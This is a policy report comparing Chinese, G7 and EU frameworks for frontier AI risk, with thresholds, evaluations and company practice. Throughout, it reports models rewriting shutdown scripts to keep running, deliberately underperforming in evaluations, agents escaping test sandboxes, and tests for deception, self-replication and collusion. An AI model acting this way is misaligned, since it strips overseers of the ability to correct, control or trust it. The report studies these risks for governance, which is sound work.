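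Data filtering and capability testing can each catch risks that the other misses. A model trained without any weapons documents may still work out a dangerous answer from ordinary chemistry, and only a test of its abilities would reveal this. But testing happens after the model has learned the material, and if the developer then releases the weights for anyone to download, it cannot remove that knowledge from the downloaded copies. Filtering therefore matters more for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies publish.

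Beijing has also raised the chemical part of this risk at a higher level than TC260. On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control that called risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first policy document in which the central government highlighted the danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that China raised the chemical risk because it had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and wanted to draw attention to it.

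### Cyber offence: an attacker, or no attacker

The G7 Code's item on cyber capabilities covers discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them and using them operationally. It adds that the same capabilities help defenders and that a developer may have good reason to include them. The EU Code sets a higher threshold, focusing on large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, and on models that make such attacks much easier or more damaging. A chatbot that helps a beginner write a crude virus would probably not meet that threshold.

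Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework also covers attacks by beginners, since its first concern is attacks that people launch using ordinary language. TC260 expects these to become larger, more persistent and harder to detect. It adds that agents that attack on their own initiative could, in severe cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning.

An agent that attacks without instructions would fall at least partly under loss of control in the EU Code, because the model's conduct is at fault and no malicious person is involved. TC260 lists it under cybersecurity. One company could therefore run a test for cyber offence while another runs the same test for loss of control. The timing also differs. The G7 and the EU want developers to assess cyber capabilities before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. TC260 attributes the autonomous attack partly to poor isolation and monitoring,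 which depend heavily on whoever runs the agent.

None of these entries names a hostile state, but Chinese officials are more direct. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a government outlet. The Straits Times reports that Chen considered such advanced US models a possible serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure. Chinese and European regulators could therefore agree on wording about malicious attackers while having different attackers in mind.

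### Loss of control: self-replication, shutdown and deceived evaluators

The wording differs most on loss of control, a term that does not appear in the Hiroshima Code's first action. The closest item there concerns models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 did not explain what harm would follow, but both behaviours are specific enough for a developer to test for before release.

The EU Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It traces the risk to causes such as misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what people intended), self-replication, deception and evasion of oversight. The risk comes from the model itself, so even a well-meaning company can create it.

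The entry on unexpected behaviour is the most concrete passage in version 3.0 of the TC260 framework. It gives examples of models that altered a shutdown script or deliberately performed worse under evaluation. TC260 says these models break rules to complete a task or reach a goal, and it does not attribute malice or self-awareness to them. It expects that as models become more autonomous, safety constraints may fail, and models may avoid human intervention or abuse their permissions.

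These examples cover two of the three abilities in the EU definition. People cannot reliably direct a model that refuses instructions or shut down one that disables its shutdown script. TC260's examples do not cover the third ability, modifying a model, which people could lose if a model resisted retraining.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the EU Code of Practice both cover models that deceive their evaluators. The Framework lists this deception among the risks. The EU Code also addresses it in its rules for testing, under which signatories should minimise the chance that a model misleads its testers, for instance by hiding what it can do. The EU Code's approach is more useful to a laboratory because it makes the problem part of the test design, but the Framework gives concrete examples.

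TC260 also describes a more extreme worst outcome than the EU text does. Version 1.0 of its framework already included AI competing with humans for control, and The Straits Times reports that version 2.0 added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence beforehand. In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 asks for timely measures against risks to human survival and development. The EU definition covers only people losing the ability to control the model, and how serious the result is depends on the AI Act's general types of harm.

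TC260 addresses loss of control both in training, when developers can make unexpected behaviour less likely, and after release, when most of the measures under its fifth principle apply. The agent guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 also apply mainly after release. They say developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also use the narrower term "operational loss of control", which fits an agent that goes wrong during a task better than a machine that competes with humanity.

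### A wider comparison of Chinese and American documents

In a larger comparison published in May 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues examined 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, standards, party documents, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and sorted passages into categories adapted from AGORA, a policy database. They added one risk category, dangerous capabilities, which covers CBRN, cyber offence, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

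This produced 430 quotations, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. Two authors independently rated how far the two countries agreed in each category, then discussed and settled any differences in their ratings. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement alongside important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

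Agreement between the two countries was rated strong in only two of the eight risk categories, poor reliability and users' lack of information about the AI they deal with. It was moderate on robustness, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. The two countries therefore agreed most on ordinary product quality, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks that dominate diplomatic talks about AI.

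Agreement varies widely within the dangerous capabilities category. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, some on cyberattacks and much less on persuasion. They found some concern in China about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States.

Even on CBRN, China and the United States took different approaches. CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank, included hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark, but under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. A model would pass by refusing to produce forbidden text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead called for an assessment of how much AI adds to what an attacker can already find on the internet, weighed against how much it helps defenders. TC260's position was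 unsettled at the time. It mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its safety standard for generative AI, then removed the passage in a later draft.

One weakness of the method is that the authors relied on discussion and sample checks instead of calculating a formal measure of how consistently different coders sorted the same passages. The American side is also lopsided, with 161 of its 189 quotations coming from state executive documents. Biden's order, which the US government has since rescinded, is especially prominent among them. Of the corporate documents, thirteen came from China and only three from the United States.

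The study's selection of documents matters more for a comparison with the G7 and the EU. The United States is only one G7 member, and the study left out international declarations to focus on texts written for domestic readers. Its analysis ended in June 2024, before the first TC260 framework and a year before the EU Code. It is therefore best read as a baseline, and one of its findings is clearly out of date. In 2024, Chinese concern about models that evade oversight took searching to find, but Version 3.0 of the framework has an entry on the subject with a box of examples.

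### Whether a shared risk is a shared priority

Shared wording is weak evidence of how much testing or political attention a risk receives. The clearest Chinese evidence on priorities comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and helps set national AI standards. On 24 November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT proposed that policymakers rank risks by how severe and likely the harm is and how mature the technology is.

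CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to the risk that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) becomes self-aware or escapes control. It considered the possible harm very severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It ranked chatbot data leaks in certain industries higher, at medium, because they are likely and the technology is mature, although the harm is fairly small. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

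The EU Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories with a systemic-risk model to assess loss of control, because it is one of the four risks on the compulsory list. A signatory that considers the danger remote can reflect that in its conclusions, but must still assess it.

CAICT's testing matched its ranking of the risks. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When the testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused fewer than 40 percent of the requests. The report did not discuss CBRN, which the newsletter called surprising because CAICT's president had stressed the subject in public. At the end of 2025,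 CAICT therefore treated cyber offence as a working priority and loss of control as something to watch, but left out CBRN, although version 2.0 of the TC260 framework included all three.

CAICT, however, answers to a different part of the government from TC260, and its ranking does not bind the CAC. The Straits Times reports that an expert interpretation on the CAC's website linked the principle on preventing loss of control to threats to human survival and mentioned a possible scenario of AI "breaking loose". In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". On 10 September, AI Safety in China led its brief with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and risks from AI in biology. Version 3.0 followed four days later. In that version's fifth principle, TC260 names agents whose behaviour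 escapes control as a prominent risk.

Events had also changed one of CAICT's three inputs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the isolation of a test run by the British AI Security Institute. These incidents fall well short of the self-aware general intelligence that CAICT had in mind, but they show that smaller failures of control already happen, and by CAICT's own method a harm that occurs in current systems should rank higher. Safeguards have not clearly kept pace. The headline finding of a May 2026 report from Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform was that protection against misuse was improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

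Other evidence suggests that regulators still spend more time on older concerns. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, they cover how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre did not mention loss of control either when listing gaps in testing at the launch of version 3.0 a year later. 央广网 reports that Wang also called for better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. The interview indicates which issues compliance staff are likely to face first, although one interview cannot establish an agency's priorities.

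On balance, loss of control has become a higher priority in China since CAICT's report, more clearly for agents already in use than for a future superintelligence. Top leaders have made strong political statements about it, but there is much less evidence of routine testing than there is for coding models. In version 3.0, TC260 describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority and preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance, so it does not propose to slow development.

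Chinese officials can take loss of control over AI seriously and still reject a proposed remedy, especially one from a competitor. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, called for a worldwide "pacing of the frontier", which would need China's cooperation. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing rejected the plan while publishing its own updated framework. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

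## Chinese frontier risk frameworks: thresholds, tests and company practice

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. Developers of frontier models more often start from what a model can do, and decide in advance which abilities would make it too dangerous to release without further safeguards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares Chinese, American and European texts, finds this method in the safety frameworks of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The most detailed Chinese text of this type is the Shanghai framework, which comes from a research laboratory and an AI safety organisation, not from a regulator or a large commercial developer. Its influence therefore depends on whether companies choose to use it.

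### Six stages, from naming a risk to assigning responsibility

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of the framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. In November 2026, Concordia AI added a companion for open-weight models together with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), has the same six stages as version 2.0:

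1. Identification: developers find and describe the ways in which a model could cause serious harm.
2. Thresholds: they fix the outcomes they will not accept, and the warning signs that come before them.
3. Analysis: they test the model and study its likely uses, starting before development and continuing after release.
4. Evaluation: they compare the results with the thresholds and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
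5. Mitigation: they reduce the risk and evaluate again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Governance: they assign responsibility within the company and let outsiders examine the process.

The first stage distinguishes four kinds of risk by the source of the threat, according to AI45Lab's project web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders, and loss-of-control risks from a model's own tendency to undermine control. Accident risks come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure, and systemic risks from a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions.

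Systemic risks in this sense resemble TC260's derivative risks more than they resemble the AI Act's systemic risk, which is tied to the most capable models. Loss of control has its own category here, while TC260 spreads it across all three of its classes. The category includes a slow form of loss of control, in which people gradually give up oversight without any AI system resisting them.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

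A red line is an outcome that no developer should allow. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

Evaluators judge how close a model is to a line by considering three dimensions together. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including its rules and means of oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Evaluators pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, which determine whether the harm can happen.

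A model that can find mistakes in laboratory protocols could give a group that is trying and failing to grow a dangerous pathogen the capability it lacks. The danger is smaller if the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can block such questions and close accounts, than if the group can run the model on its own computers. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a test of ability alone cannot show whether the risk crosses a threshold.

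Tse and colleagues add societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. If every company that makes DNA to order screens its customers' requests, the same biological knowledge is less dangerous. A model crosses a threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. This suits a problem whose parts interact, but two careful assessors could place the same model in different zones. Resilience also differs between countries, while a downloadable model reaches all of them at once, so on this logic the limit would have to suit the least prepared country.

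The zones turn the judgement into a decision. The table combines the general definitions with the version for open-weight models. The general definitions come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on its first round of tests.

| Zone | General consequence | Consequence for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if the risk stays acceptable even for maliciously modified copies |
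| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or use through the developer's servers while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspension or postponement; after a release, only platforms, users and others downstream can still respond |

### Lower thresholds for open weights

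For models in the yellow zone, Version 2.0 relies on customer identity checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where it runs. All three require the developer to control access, which is impossible once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that an ability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

They distinguish four groups of people who might use the weights, from ordinary users to actors with almost the resources of the original developer. The groups matter most in combination, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user can then download the dangerous model without any special skill.

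A developer should therefore measure what the most capable attacker could extract from the weights, which may be much more than the released model does when asked. Testers have to attack the model themselves by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful examples or editing its weights, and auditors need access to its internal workings. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widened as models got larger.

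They also want developers to compare each model with what is already available. If a new model can do only what cheap existing tools already do, its marginal risk is small. A release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below the frontier needs only light measures. The comparison saves effort, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that several releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot, so developers should review from time to time whether the threshold needs to move.

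Filtering dangerous material out of training data is among the best-supported safeguards. Models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to repair after training, and they showed no loss on unrelated tasks in the studies. By contrast, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can undo leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. These findings support TC260's earlier advice to keep weapons data out of training sets, at least for open models. Filtering still fails if a user includes the missing documents in a prompt.

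After a model is released, the platforms where people find and download it, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, hold much of the remaining leverage. In version 2.0 of its own framework, TC260 had already asked open-source communities to help write shared rules and name prohibited uses. But the original restrictions often do not carry over when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version.

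Tse and colleagues include loss of control in the red lines they adopt, but leave it out of the open-weight risks they examine because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. In the same month, Concordia AI published relevant results from a test of a DeepSeek model, discussed below.

### What the Shanghai laboratory tested

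For its first technical report, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models available before 10 July 2025, 13 with open weights and 5 proprietary. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To see whether more capable models pose greater risks, the laboratory chose older and newer versions of the same families, and both ordinary and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

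| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; knowledge of hazardous substances and refusal to share it | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
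| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in an evaluation | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow a set objective while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying the model's weights and software to other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
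| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

Collusion has no zone because the laboratory treats it as a systemic risk, which nobody can judge from one model's capability alone. No model crossed a red line in any area, but safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined among newer models.

On persuasion, most of the 18 models landed in the yellow zone, where the framework calls for controlled deployment. Only five of the models were proprietary, so several in the yellow zone must already have been available for anyone to download. Either their developers took too much risk or the yellow line for persuasion is too strict to guide decisions. The developers could hardly have followed the framework, which the laboratory published only that month, but a warning that covers most models does little to separate the dangerous ones from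 the rest.

The biological and chemical result is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone and said it would need detailed threat modelling to go further. A model that knows about hazardous substances does not necessarily help anyone make a weapon, since attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Low scores are also harder to trust because a model may deliberately underperform.

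The laboratory published version 1.5 in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five of the original areas, using more complex cyberattack scenarios and including newer models in its persuasion tests. For uncontrolled research and development, it examines "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they extend their own memory and tools. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce the risks. Because both the tasks and the models changed, results from the two reports do not form a single trend. The five areas do not include biological and chemical risks, although these are among the dangers on which Chinese, G7 and EU texts agree most closely.

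Others in China are building similar tests. In the same month, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a framework from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance for evaluating frontier risks. With two sets of tests, a developer can check one result against the other, but it can also choose to report the more flattering one.

### A running measure of risk

Unlike a technical report, Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its measurements over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* announced the platform and its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. According to that announcement, the platform tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI built it to fill a gap between companies'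 own assessments, which follow no common standard, and one-off outside tests, which show no trend.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a much stronger warning than the platform's mixed findings in May.

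Some of the increase may come from the change of version, because new tests can move an index even if the models stay the same. Only a rerun of older models on the new tests would separate this effect from a change in the models themselves. An index can show that risk is growing across the industry, but unlike a red line, it does not require a developer to stop a release when its model's number goes up.

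### Industry commitments without thresholds

Chinese companies had made safety commitments before the Shanghai framework existed. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance of China.

The signatories agreed to set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life, and red-team their models, with testers acting as attackers. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and research the safety of frontier systems. In July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference, the alliance expanded the text to cover the prevention of frontier risks and international cooperation.

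The political setting favoured such additions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that leading Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned at the event that self-improving AI could escape control.

The commitments resemble the Hiroshima Code more than the Shanghai framework. They name sound practices but set no thresholds, so a company can run every test it promised, find a serious danger and still release the model without breaking the commitments. Z.AI had gone further in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks.

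### What Chinese developers do

Eighteen months after Seoul, little had appeared in public. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared company frameworks with the EU Code. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute found no public safety framework for the other three companies in the comparison, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

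Z.AI was already more open than this finding suggests. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, noted that Z.AI had shared more about its risk assessments than before. They also found disclosures across the industry inadequate, with important risks missing and outside reviews "far from independent".

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best Chinese example of a safety concern changing how a model reached the public. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first gave access to vetted security partners, who examined the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, present this as an example of choosing the right release channel rather than only deciding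 whether to release.

The sequence matches the options for the yellow zone, although they do not assign GLM-5.3 to any zone. Staging the release gave defenders time to find weaknesses and gave Z.AI a chance to stop, but it ended with Z.AI irreversibly releasing the weights, as it would otherwise have done on the first day. How much staging reduced the risk depends on what Z.AI fixed in the meantime and whether it would have withheld the weights if the results had been bad.

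DeepSeek instead commissioned an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek had no say in the tests or findings, and the two parties agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the results. This partly addresses the complaint about outside reviews, though DeepSeek still chose and paid the evaluator.

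Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. The model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on selected biological tests and might help with tasks such as correcting failed laboratory work.

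Although the model's abilities were modest, its protections were weak. When testers adapted their attacks to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding filters around the model, known as guardrails, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these filters. Concordia AI therefore stresses that a less capable model is not always safer to deploy.

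The model also rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, compared with 12 percent with them. The difference is evidence for including loss of control in a framework for open weights, because open release makes it easy to run a model without guardrails. The evidence is not conclusive, since the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test and may behave differently in ordinary use. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

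The evaluation also falls short of Concordia AI's own recommendations for open models. The companion framework calls for full access to the weights and tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions, but the testers used the model only through an interface on a server. The assessment was published on 26 November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. It can inform users and DeepSeek's next release, but it came too late to guide the initial decision to release this model.

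Other companies have taken narrower steps. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods against agents that cheat on their tasks, and measures to curb the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Companies can also register for the 2026 safety assessments run by the state-affiliated institute CAICT. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT issues certificates and publishes results. Outsiders cannot learn from any of these steps in advance which finding would block a release.

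### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI from the United States and Mistral from France, with Mistral last. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran broader tests and worked with a range of outside testers. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one.

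The grades weaken the simple contrast between careful Western companies and careless Chinese ones. Mistral and xAI both signed the safety chapter of the EU Code in 2025, but this formal commitment to write a safety framework did not by itself earn them a passing grade. xAI had a framework with numerical limits, one of which required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the test can check this limit, but the institute criticised xAI in its December 2025 report for not specifying how a breach would lead to protective measures. The Shanghai framework uses its zones to link breaches to protective measures.

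An index like this partly measures how much companies disclose, so a developer that publishes little will score badly even if it tests well in private. DeepSeek's grade also predates the Concordia AI assessment. The next edition will give a first indication of whether outside testing improves the standing of a company that has not published its own thresholds.

### Beside the framework that the EU Code requires

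Signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter must write a safety and security framework for their models. METR has drafted a sample for a fictional developer. An earlier version, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), draws mainly on the EU Code, though METR warns that it may not follow the Code in every detail. The later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has separate parts on mitigations, evaluation standards, monitoring, model reports and responsibility. Most of these have a counterpart in the Shanghai framework and its companion.

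| Point | Shanghai framework and companion | Framework under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Two organisations, for any developer; Z.AI joined for the companion | Each signatory, for its own models |
| Core risks | Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control | The same, plus radiological and nuclear risks |
| Thresholds | Shared red and yellow lines | Tiers of risk that the signatory defines |
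| Decision | Green, yellow or red zone | Signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable before it proceeds |
| Outside assessment | Audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier | Independent external assessors, with exceptions |
| After release | Continuous monitoring; indirect signals for open weights | Monitoring of the model on the market |
| Reports | Public model cards, technical reports and test data | Model reports for the AI Office |
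| Responsibility | Risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability | Defined responsibilities, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture |
| If a developer ignores it | No penalty | A signatory must show compliance with the AI Act in another way |

The largest difference in method is in the thresholds. The EU Code lets companies define their own tiers, so they can adapt them to their models, but this makes comparison harder. Shared red lines make comparison easier in principle, because every company measures against the same outcomes. However, red lines are not binding unless companies adopt them, whereas a signatory to the EU Code must record its tiers in a document that the AI Office can examine.

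The companion is more specific on open weights and on some disclosures. Tse and colleagues want developers of reasoning models to state whether their monitors inspect the whole chain of reasoning or only the final answer. A model could plan something harmful in its reasoning and still give a harmless-looking reply, so monitoring only the final answer could miss the plan.

### Converging texts and missing adopters

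There is evidence beyond similar headings that the two approaches are converging. Both start with a list of severe risks, require tests before release and connect the results to a decision. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that tested DeepSeek's model, calls its report a systemic risk assessment, the EU's term, and the report's five areas all fall under the EU Code's four compulsory risks. Cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control match by name, while biological and chemical risks both belong to CBRN. In 2026, the AI Office also selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which brings a Chinese evaluator into the European discussion about who should test models.

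The objection is that this convergence is mostly among people who write frameworks and run tests. No Chinese company is on METR's list of published frontier safety policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can define a red zone, but neither decides whether Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI releases a model. DeepSeek paid for an evaluation without announcing a threshold for the result. Z.AI took part in the companion, but the text recommends procedures to developers in general and does not commit the company to follow them.

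The objection describes company policy better than company behaviour. GLM-5.3 came out in stages because of dual-use risks, and DeepSeek submitted to tests and could not suppress the unflattering results. Such evidence from Chinese developers was scarce a year earlier. But both decisions were voluntary and each concerned a single model, and a company under commercial pressure can decide differently next time.

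Z.AI is best placed to answer the critics. For its next model, it could publish the zone it assigned and the tests behind that judgement, and say who had the authority to stop the release. Outsiders know the order in which Z.AI widened access to GLM-5.3, but not which test result would have led it to keep the weights private.

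## How each text turns a risk into a duty to act

A company that signs the EU Code must set limits in advance on how dangerous a model may be when it goes on the market. Outsiders know of no such limit for Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Under the TC260 framework, a developer grades the risk of a particular use of AI and chooses safeguards to match. The G7 asks organisations to test their systems and reduce the risks they find, but leaves them to judge when the remaining risk is too high.

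### Grades for uses in the TC260 framework

In the second principle of version 3.0, TC260 names three dimensions for grading a risk: the application scenario (the setting in which people rely on the AI), the level of intelligence (roughly how much the AI can do by itself) and the scale of use. The countermeasures should then match the grade. A model that suggests films to a few thousand subscribers would rank low. If a grid operator used the same model to balance a province's electricity supply, its grade would rise because of the scenario and the scale.

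TC260 introduced this system in version 2.0, with five levels from low to extremely severe risk. Sheehan and Singer found it relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt it. A banking regulator and a health regulator could then put the same model on different levels. That is reasonable, since mistakes in loan decisions and diagnoses do different kinds of harm, but it means a developer can't give a general-purpose model one risk level that applies in every sector.

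The formal grading standard that TC260 began preparing in September 2025 could settle some of this. It would need to explain how to measure the level of intelligence and what to do when the dimensions suggest different grades. For example, a tutoring app with ten million pupils has enormous scale in a fairly harmless setting, while a surgical robot in a single hospital has a small scale in a dangerous one. TC260's report on agent safety, which AI Safety in China summarised in spring 2026, also proposes a separate standard for classifying the security of agent applications. Unless TC260 aligns the two standards, a company could have to grade the same agent twice.

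央广网 reports that the measures call for companies to build safety requirements into every stage of a product's life, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. Geopolitechs's examples from version 2.0 include checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs and adding watermarks during operation. For extreme situations, Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let people stop a system quickly.

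In the interview that 华侨网 reposted, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said a company should apply stricter safeguards if it grades a risk as high during product development, and can relax them if the grade is lower. This sliding scale is flexible, but it doesn't identify a result at which the developer has to stop. TC260 does want prompt action against dangers to the public, national security and human survival, but a company with a worrying test result would have to decide for itself whether the result was that serious.

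Some Chinese legal scholars would prefer firmer categories. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University published a draft AI law that prohibits certain uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. According to AI Safety in China, the draft also has a high-risk category for areas such as critical infrastructure, courts, education and healthcare. These categories are closer to the AI Act's treatment of finished products than to TC260's grades. The draft is only a proposal, and two articles in state media that month argued against a unified national AI law for now.

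### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The first of the ten commitments in the EU Code's safety chapter is to write a safety and security framework. METR (2025) takes this to mean that a company must describe how it will carry out commitments two to four, which cover risk assessment, and five and six, which cover safety measures and security. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so a company can't simply copy what most of its competitors do.

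To identify risks, the signatory starts with the four compulsory ones, then looks for others that the model might pose. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. One scenario for cyber offence might be a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks and encrypt patient records. The scenario helps testers choose what to measure. In this case, they need to test whether the model can carry an attack through from the first deceptive email to the locked database, rather than whether it can answer questions about computer viruses.

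To analyse a risk, the signatory gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model's abilities and tendencies. It then models how the harm would unfold and estimates its likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a number, a position on a risk matrix or a reasoned description. Numbers are easier to compare, but little data supports them for rare catastrophes, so the EU Code is probably right not to require them. After release, the signatory continues the analysis by monitoring how people use the model.

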